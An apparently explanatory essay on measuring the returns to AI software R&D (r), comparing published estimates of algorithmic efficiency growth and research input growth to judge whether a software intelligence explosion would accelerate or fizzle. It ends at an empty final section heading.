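# How far forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on the measured rate of algorithmic progress

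## What the returns parameter measures and why one is the threshold

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve their own software while the stock of computer chips stays constant. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one better than itself. Good's argument covered machines in general, but present-day writers often focus on software because it can be improved faster than hardware. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an AI company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

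The loop could also slow down. Each improvement gives the company more or better artificial researchers, but researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. In most published models, which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software R&D (research and development). This number, written r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. An explosion requires r above one. Forecasters calculate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and published measurements of the improvement differ several-fold.

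### What counts as software

In this literature, "software" means roughly everything except the chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts as software a neural network's architecture, its training method and data, its prompts, and its scaffolding (extra code that lets a model, for example, use a web browser or work alongside copies of itself).

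Researchers mostly measure software progress as gains in efficiency. They fix a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at recognising images, and compare how much computing power systems need to reach it in different years. If the requirement halves, software efficiency has doubled, and the time this took is the efficiency doubling time. Researchers can measure the computing power needed to train a system or to run it. Training efficiency and running efficiency can improve at different rates, and the difference matters for the threshold.

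The measure leaves out a lot of progress. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation, and it is hard to say how many doublings that represents. Forethought counts a new capability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would, but this definition doesn't provide a way to measure the gain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a single measure should weigh efficiency against capability, and the existing estimates of r for AI are based on training efficiency. Forethought guesses that counting capabilities properly could as much as double r.

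### The Jones law of motion

The equation behind r comes from growth economics. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and later economists applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of A, which here stands for software efficiency. I is research input, such as the number of people working on the problem. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace but does not affect the threshold.

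The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find as discoveries accumulate, which Ord calls fishing out. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a workforce of a given size can sustain.

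A constant workforce therefore makes ever slower proportional progress whenever β is above zero. Steady exponential progress requires a workforce that keeps growing, and the ratio r = λ/β determines how much efficiency growth a given amount of workforce growth produces.

### Where the threshold comes from

While people do the research, I grows for reasons outside the equation: companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips c. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so research input is proportional to efficiency, I = cA. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

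(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Because θ and c are constant, the sign of λ − β determines whether the growth rate rises, stays the same or falls. If λ is greater than β, meaning r is above one, each improvement raises the growth rate, and efficiency follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. If the exponents are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and decelerating outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the same substitution and notes Davidson's term for the explosive case, a "software-only singularity".

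Forethought makes the same point without exponents in a toy example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, hence two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they finish it in three months. The doubling after that needs 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last and progress fizzles. This tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

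If the requirement grows only 1.5-fold each time instead, the second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third needs four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, r is about 1.71, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. A requirement that exactly doubles (two papers, four, eight) falls between the two cases. Every doubling then takes two months, and r is one.

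Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it speeds up depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1), so two models with the same r can give different paces. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives central estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average these to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, hence an r of about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and growth is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If r stays the same but λ is set to one, which ignores stepping on toes, as Forethought does in its charts, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up needs about 12 doublings. A λ of 1.40 is odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues, working with similarly sparse data,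 found that the data narrowed the plausible range for r more than the ranges for λ and β, which is a reason to trust the estimate of r more than the estimate of either exponent.

Progress can still be fast when r is below one. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together produce a roughly 30-fold gain in under a year. If r were 3, those next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

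### How literally to take the threshold

No one needs to believe that growth would actually reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. He treats the hyperbola as a curve that may fit well over some range before another process takes over. One process certain to do so is the approach to efficiency limits. Any given hardware can support only so much efficiency, and r must be zero at that limit, so an r that starts above one has to fall below one before reaching it. Forethought argues that the limits probably lie far above the first AI systems able to automate AI research, because humans were only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and because those systems will most likely have trained on orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. This is a fair argument that there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show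 how much of that improvement would happen with r above one.

Another objection, from Ord, is that the Jones law treats improvement as continuous, although AI systems arrive in generations. Improvement in generations can become infinite by a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes three months, this can't happen, however much each one improves on the last. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, might allow training in a third of the time and a tenfold gain for making the system larger. Whether companies could keep shortening runs this way is an open question.

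Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever hitting a vertical line, for example when dA/dt equals A log A. In the Jones law faster-than-exponential growth and a finite date of infinity always come together, but that is a by-product of writing the law with powers of A. It seems safest to read r > 1 as the condition for acceleration and to put little weight on the date. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that happens to cross one at the same point.)

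The step I = cA deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because its validity depends on what A measures. If A measures the efficiency of running a system, the step is close to arithmetic, because halving the computing power each researcher needs doubles the number of researchers. If A measures training efficiency, a gain produces a more capable system on the same chips, but not more systems. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the threshold of one does not always have its theoretical meaning. An r of 1.2 is therefore weaker evidence of an explosion when A measures training efficiency than when it measures running efficiency.

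The derivation also assumes that cognitive labour is the only research input. Real research also needs experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or serve a finished model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how far labour can substitute for it. Feedback through hardware, by contrast, would lower the threshold. Erdil and colleagues give the example of an economy that reinvests its output in capital, where growth explodes once r plus the exponent on capital exceeds one. With a capital exponent of a third, an r just over two thirds would be enough. The threshold of one applies when software feeds back on itself and nothing else grows.

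### Reading r off two growth rates

Estimating λ and β separately takes more data than most fields of software have. There is a shortcut if efficiency and research input have both grown exponentially for a long time. The left-hand side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, which means that A^β grows exactly as fast as I^λ. Write g_A for the efficiency growth rate and g_I for the input growth rate. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives β g_A = λ g_I, and therefore

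r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Forethought defines r using the cumulative total of research, while the Jones law uses research per year. This makes no difference when research grows exponentially at a constant rate, because the total then grows at the same rate as the yearly amount.

Erdil and colleagues call the division the naive method and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope work, though its estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or more off the steady path. The method makes it easy to see what drives the answer. The break-even rate, the value of g_A at which r is exactly one, equals g_I, so r exceeds one only if software improves faster than research input grows. An error in g_A produces a proportional error in r, so if the measured rate is 30 per cent too high, r is also 30 per cent too high.

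Such errors are easy to make because efficiency is a latent variable that researchers infer through a model. Erdil and colleagues give the example of productivity in the Chinese economy. One study, using official output data, estimated that it grew 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004. Another data set, with higher output at the start of the period, puts growth near zero. Dividing both estimates by the same growth in research effort gives appreciable returns for the first and almost none for the second. In software, an innovation may also save a great deal of computing power in large systems and little in small ones, so no single multiplier describes it.

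Casual comparisons go wrong because the growth rates in the formula are in natural-log units, while people usually quote software progress as a yearly multiplier. For example, "3x a year" means that a given level of performance needs a third of the computing power a year later. The matching rate is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, so 3x a year is a g_A of about 1.10. The doubling time in months is 8.3 divided by g_A. The last column below uses an illustrative round figure for research input, doubling every year, which makes g_I about 0.69.

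| Efficiency gain per year | g_A | Efficiency doubling time | r if research input doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.41 | 20.5 months | 0.58 |
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months | 1.00 |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 1.58 |
| 6x | 1.79 | 4.6 months | 2.58 |
| 9x | 2.20 | 3.8 months | 3.17 |

Going from 3x to 6x a year doubles the multiplier but raises r by only about 63 per cent, because the logarithm of 6 is 1.63 times the logarithm of 3. To double r, efficiency would have to grow 9x a year, which would halve the doubling time. Estimates that are far apart as multipliers can therefore be closer together in r, but the difference can still put them on opposite sides of the threshold. Cutting the estimate from 3x to 1.5x lowers r by the same amount that going to 6x raises it, and in the table that is enough to move r from well above one to well below it.

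Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold for an explosion. Two of the three 90 per cent credible intervals extend below one, the lowest to 0.38, and the intervals take the chosen measures of efficiency and research input as given. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Does r stay on one side of one when measurement error is carried through the division used to calculate it?

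## Choosing the efficiency growth rate

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend more on the efficiency growth rate, g_A, than on any other input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with six uncertain inputs and found that knowing g_A exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five exactly would remove only 24 per cent. Published central estimates of g_A range from about 0.5 to about 4. Part of this spread is noise, but researchers have also measured several different things and called them all software progress.

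The feedback loop depends on the growth in research work done per unit of compute. If the same chips do twice as much useful research as they did a year ago, g_A is 0.69, regardless of changes in training costs or test scores. Nobody has measured this rate directly, so forecasters use a rate measured for something else, which can be wrong for this purpose even if the measurement is accurate.

### Early estimates from image recognition

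The early estimates came from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) re-implemented popular open-source models from the years after 2012 and worked out how much computing power it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, which is a g_A of 0.52.

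This design makes it fairly clear what improved, because accuracy stays fixed and the researchers did the re-implementations themselves. However, it measures the saving at only one level of accuracy, which later classifiers far exceeded. The saving at a higher level could be quite different.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of computing power, training data and better algorithms on ImageNet performance. They estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, which gives a g_A of 0.92. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or a g_A of 2.08 to 0.33. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, gives the same estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.244 to 0.775.

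The two ImageNet figures, both of which Forethought uses in its forecast, differ by a factor of almost 1.8. They are consistent, since 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. But either could serve as the central value for computer vision, and the choice directly affects r.

### Language models up to 2023

The standard rate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with figures for how well each one predicted text from standard collections such as WikiText and the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's errors shrink as it grows:

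loss = P/N^a + Q/D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the amount of training text, and P, Q, a and b are constants. Ho and colleagues represent better software by letting each parameter and each word of text count for more over time, so the effective N and D grow at constant rates even if the model stays the same size. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to g_A.

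They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a growth rate of 0.99 natural-log units per year (0.58 to 1.85). When they pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the median was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

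The doubling time of 8.4 months corresponds to 2.7x a year, but people usually quote this result as "3x a year". Rounding up to 3x raises g_A from 0.99 to 1.10, which makes r 11 per cent higher without any new evidence.

Two problems are more serious than rounding. Developers adopted better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the data. The equation also treats every laboratory as equally advanced on any given date. An Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, acknowledges that this is clearly false. It reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The post also gives a new 95 per cent interval, based on updated data, of 1.5x to 64x a year, or 0.41 to 4.16 in log units. This is wide enough to be compatible with nearly every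 other estimate of g_A.

The fitted trend also compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues (2024) found no direct example of even a 10,000x gain in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of network with and without particular innovations, and measured a total gain of only 7.9x in small training runs. They could account for a gain of 6,930x over 2012 to 2023, or 2.2x a year, only by extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023. That rate is a g_A of 0.80, about a fifth below the fitted estimate, which is fairly close agreement for such different methods. Gains that need large training runs are a difficulty for any forecast that holds compute fixed, and a literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the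 largest historical advances were of this kind.

### Estimates that include recent models

All of these rates cover periods ending in 2023 or earlier, and the language-model rates cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which includes fine-tuning a pre-trained model and teaching it to reason at length before it answers. The old tests have also become too easy for current models, and individual benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, before researchers can find a trend.

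Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, through the other models and tests that connect them.

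The next step was to convert capability into compute. Ho and colleagues wrote

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained from each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models met this condition, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a g_A of 1.79.

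Twelve models therefore determine k, the conversion rate between compute and capability. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first LLaMA generation on its own gives 5x a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues doubt the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year, or a g_A of 0 to 3.91.

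Other ways of analysing the same data also change the central value. Estimating k from all models with known training compute, regardless of family, gives 2.7x a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the method attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20x, but it also has difficulty separating the two causes. In log units these estimates are 0.99 and 3.00, so r differs by a factor of three depending on how the same data are analysed.

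Two other estimates fall between the extremes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different statistical model and obtained a rate of 1.27 (interval 0.67 to 3.61), or about 3.6x a year. The Epoch AI post gives a guess of 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, and warns that the guess might change from one day to the next. A simple comparison also supports the middle of the range. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

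### Catching up and moving the frontier

The fastest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of model capability, it takes the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them and fits a line through their compute requirements over time. In the median fit, the required compute falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights some capability levels more heavily, based on the author's judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, which makes the doubling time two months and g_A about 4.1.

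The title's term "catch-up" explains part of the difference. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the capability that better software adds to the most advanced models. Catch-up can be much faster because developers can learn from the model that got there first. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so this would count as a gain of more than 30x. Distillation also can't produce a model more capable than the teacher, so it does little to advance the frontier.

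Frontier progress is harder to observe because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods for comparison. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to it by excluding distilled models and tracking the most capable models of their time. This gave a rate of 6x a year, which fell to 5x when they included distilled models, so distillation doesn't seem to drive their result. This evidence is weak, though, because companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled. When the researchers instead tracked the models with the best software for their date, whether or not these were the most capable, they got 9x a year.

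Trend lines fitted to a few record-setting models are also unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, this pair implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. That figure is implausible, but less extreme pairs can distort a fitted line unnoticed. Newer models are also more likely to owe part of their score to preparation for the benchmark. MIRI's author seems to discount the headline figures somewhat, and expects efficiency to improve about 20x over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

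A rate that describes catch-up progress can still be useful for estimating r. Running equally good artificial researchers on less compute is catch-up progress, and it contributes directly to the feedback loop. The 16x and 60x figures are a problem because they describe the compute needed to train a model rather than to run one.

### Training a model and running it

Tadepalli argues that running efficiency belongs in the numerator because it sets how many artificial researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. He also counts better work at the same running cost as an efficiency gain, so a model that writes better code on the same task supplies more research labour. This is close to the definition needed for r.

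Training efficiency and running efficiency can move in opposite directions. If a new reasoning model matches an older model's score after a tenth of the training compute, but uses five times as much compute on each answer, training efficiency has risen tenfold while the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run has fallen by 80 per cent. Developers also often make the reverse trade, training a small model for longer than is efficient for training alone so that it needs less compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model roughly tenfold.

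Forecasters who put a training rate into r anyway rely on the one-for-one assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

Direct evidence on running efficiency is scarce. The main estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, Tadepalli's primary source. The paper tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models whose weights anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This corresponds to a g_A of 1.17, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.91.

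The hardware adjustment and the use of open models are both important. Unadjusted prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and companies can cut prices for reasons unrelated to software. Even the adjusted rate may include savings from longer training. If compute stopped growing, a company would have to take the compute for that extra training from its fixed stock of chips, so 1.17 could be somewhat too high for an explosion on fixed hardware. The estimate also covers a small group of models over a short period, April 2024 to November 2025, and is based on answering science questions, which differs from doing research.

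Because the evidence is thin, Tadepalli pools four rates. He gives half the weight to the running rate of 1.17 and a sixth each to three training rates: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for the small part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on the size of the training run. The pooled rate is 0.92, with a 95 per cent range of 0.42 to 2.02. But the four rates are estimates of different quantities, and pooling makes sense when several people have measured the same quantity with independent errors. Leaving out only the 0.09 would raise the pooled rate to about 1.08.

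Some researchers measure sample efficiency, which is how much experience a system needs to learn. Florian Dorner (2021) found that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of play needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated physics tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. An algorithm can learn from fewer games by doing more computation on each one, so these gains may not save any compute. The sample efficiency rate might matter if AI research turned out to be short of data, but it shouldn't stand in for g_A in the usual calculation of r.

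### Better data and uneven progress

Forethought's definition of software includes training data, and the measured rates also include the effect of better data. When a model reaches the same performance with less text, the method of Ho and colleagues (2024) can't distinguish a better algorithm from better text. The Epoch AI post suggests that data is the larger cause, drawing on an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

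Whether to count gains from better data in g_A depends on who could produce them after automation. If AI researchers can write, filter and test better data on a fixed stock of chips, the gains belong in g_A like any other improvement. If the gains come from paying thousands of human experts to write examples, a company's research staff didn't produce them, and dividing g_A by the growth of that staff makes research look more productive than it was. No published estimate of g_A separates the two sources, so the direction of this error is clearer than its size.

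The other common assumption, which the shortcut r = g_A/g_I depends on, is that progress happens at a constant rate. There are signs that it comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gain it measures, in log terms, to the move from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) to transformers, the design behind present-day language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute a much smaller gain to the transformer, about 7x, but this still equals nearly two years of progress at their average rate. They also tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a marked change only at the start of 2017, but had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

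Reasoning models may have been another jump. Epoch AI lists one estimate that the early ones brought a gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. A tenfold gain adds 2.30 to the natural logarithm of efficiency. Spread over a two-year window, that raises the measured g_A by 1.15, which is more than the entire standard language-model rate. Spread over 11 years, it adds only 0.21. The MIRI figures cover about two years, during which reasoning models arrived, so they could be high partly because of their timing.

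The underlying pace may also have increased. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the capability of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year against 0.35. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because capability growth reflects compute as well as software, and when the researchers tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time. The break also came some months before reasoning models appeared. The data can't yet distinguish a single large jump from a lasting change of pace. A forecaster who uses a rate from the last two years is assuming that the change will last.

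### A common scale and a rule for choosing

The table puts the estimates into the same units. The intervals are for g_A and differ in their level of confidence.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | g_A | Doubling time | Interval for g_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 0.52 | 16 months | none available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5x | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.33–2.08 (95%) |
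| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 0.58–1.85 (95%); 0.41–4.16 on updated data |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute, small experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.2x | 0.80 | 10.4 months | none available |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 3.6x | 1.27 | 6.5 months | 0.67–3.61 (95%) |
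| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute, most capable models | 6x | 1.79 | 4.6 months | 0–3.91 (across model families) |
| Epoch AI post | Personal guess, all training compute | 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 0.69–3.91 (80%) |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2.77 to 4.09 | 2 to 3 months | 0.69–5.30 (80%, forecast for the next year) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running cost, open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2x | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 0.43–1.91 (90%) |
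| Tadepalli | Weighted pool of running and training rates | 2.5x | 0.92 | 9 months | 0.42–2.02 (95%) |

A reasonable rule is to choose the row that most closely measures research work per unit of running compute, then check that it covers the same years as the research input figures. The rate of 1.17 from *The Price of Progress* best meets the first criterion. Its weaknesses are a reason to consider the whole interval, but they don't make a training rate a better measure of how many researchers a data centre can run.

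The second test can change which rate to choose. The 2024 language-model rate of 0.99 is the better match for research input over the decade to 2023, partly because it averages over at least one large jump. The 6x estimate (1.79) is a sensible high case for the years since 2023, provided the forecaster states that it uses a gain in training as a proxy for a gain in research labour. The MIRI figures are suited instead to estimating how soon a rival with less compute could match today's best model.

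If research input doubles every year, as in the earlier example, these three choices imply an r between 1.4 and 2.6. The lower end of the running-cost interval, 0.43, would give an r of about 0.6.

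## Measuring the growth of research input

Estimates of the annual growth rate of research input, g_I, range from about 0.2 to 1.3 in natural-log units (1.2x to 3.7x a year), depending on what forecasters count. Forecasters need one of these figures, as well as a rate of efficiency improvement, to calculate r. If software improves 3x a year, r is well above one if research input doubles yearly, but slightly below one if input grows 3.2x a year.

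The growth of research input is hard to measure, even though companies know how many people they employ. The Jones law requires counting all the effort that produced the measured gain, wherever it took place, and nobody keeps such a record. The right measure should make the law fit best, but Erdil and colleagues think the data often can't identify it. In many cases, no available measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect at all, so forecasters have to choose a measure by judgement.

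### Papers, authors and staff

The number of papers published in a field is a common proxy for research input. Ho and Whitfill used it for their three subfields, counting papers on deep learning together with, for example, computer vision or natural language processing. Paper counts give more weight to productive researchers, and they cover universities as well as companies. But they are a poor measure of the work of the many people who train models at companies without publishing what they learn.

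Forecasters can also measure research input by counting authors. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, starts from a report of about 20,000 unique authors on machine-learning papers in 2019. It assumes that there are now 50,000 researchers, paid around $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year in total. These are guesses, but an error in the size of the workforce doesn't affect the estimate of r if it is proportionally the same every year. For example, counting only 40 per cent of researchers each year still gives the right growth rate.

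Staff numbers are a closer measure of the work that produces leading models. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year (a rate of about 0.85) since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tadepalli cites growth of roughly 140 per cent a year (0.88) for AI laboratories in general, but only about 23 per cent a year (0.21) for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. With the same efficiency estimate in the numerator, r would be about four times as high with the sector figure as with either of the others.

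Total headcount also doesn't necessarily track the number of researchers, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI became a large consumer business during these years, so its sales and support staff may well have grown faster than its research staff. In that case 0.85 is too high, and r computed from it is too low. New researchers may also be less productive than existing ones, which would also make 0.85 too high.

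### Adding experiment compute

Researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers. OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3, or 3.7x a year. Most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of it in 2024. A forecaster who counts only staff therefore credits the researchers with progress that came partly from running more experiments.

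The usual remedy is a weighted average:

g_I = α g_L + (1 − α) g_K

Here g_L is the growth rate of labour, g_K is the growth rate of experiment compute, and α is the labour share, the percentage rise in effective research input from one per cent more labour. Nobody has measured α directly, so forecasters infer it from budgets. Suppose a company spends twice as much on compute as on researchers, so one per cent more compute costs twice as much as one per cent more labour. If the company has divided its budget well, the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress, so the extra compute must also contribute twice as much as the extra labour. This makes 1 − α two thirds, equal to compute's share of spending.

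This argument assumes that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, and that it knows what each is worth. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if companies don't optimise, their budget shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth. A company that can't get enough chips at the going price would spend less on compute than compute's value justifies, so its budget would understate the compute share.

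Ho and Whitfill inferred the share from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute was therefore 59 per cent of the total. When they counted only research staff, added pay in the form of equity and included a broader range of research spending, the share rose to about 75 per cent. They took the middle of the range, 0.67, which makes α about 0.33. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is close to the same split. Putting in the growth rates gives

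g_I = 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 ≈ 1.15

or about 3.2x a year. The exact share hardly matters here. A compute share of 0.59 gives 1.12 and a share of 0.75 gives 1.19, because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates. (The share matters much more once compute stops growing.)

Prices are a bigger problem, because the 1.3 describes dollars spent and a dollar buys more computing power each year. Tadepalli cites a 30 per cent annual hardware improvement for the cost of running models. If the same rate applies here, experiment compute grew at about 1.56 and the combined rate rises to 1.33. Spending on labour can instead overstate the growth in labour, because some of it goes to higher pay as companies compete for a limited number of researchers. *GATE* uses an elasticity of about 0.35 between spending and labour input, so doubling the budget adds only 27 per cent to labour. Ho and Whitfill avoid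 this problem by using headcount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest dividing total research spending by a price index, but no existing index suits AI research, where compute quickly gets cheaper and wages do not.

The table converts the main estimates into yearly multipliers, which are also the break-even rates for software efficiency.

| Measure of research input | g_I | Growth per year, and efficiency gain needed for r = 1 |
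|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff, whole sector | 0.21 | 1.2x |
| OpenAI staff since November 2022 | 0.85 | 2.3x |
| Staff of AI laboratories since ChatGPT | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| Cunningham and colleagues, labour and compute | 1.10 | 3x |
| Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures, labour and compute | 1.15 | 3.2x |
| OpenAI compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7x |

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, 2.7x a year, exceeds the growth of OpenAI's staff but not the combined growth of its staff and compute. Tadepalli uses a staff-based rate of 0.86 as his baseline, because compute in his model runs automated researchers and has no role in experiments. The upper end of his range is 1.15. The lower end, 0.64, is the same proportional distance below the baseline and isn't based on separate evidence. The combined measure is better for explaining past progress, since both labour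 and compute contributed to it.

### Ideas from outside the laboratory

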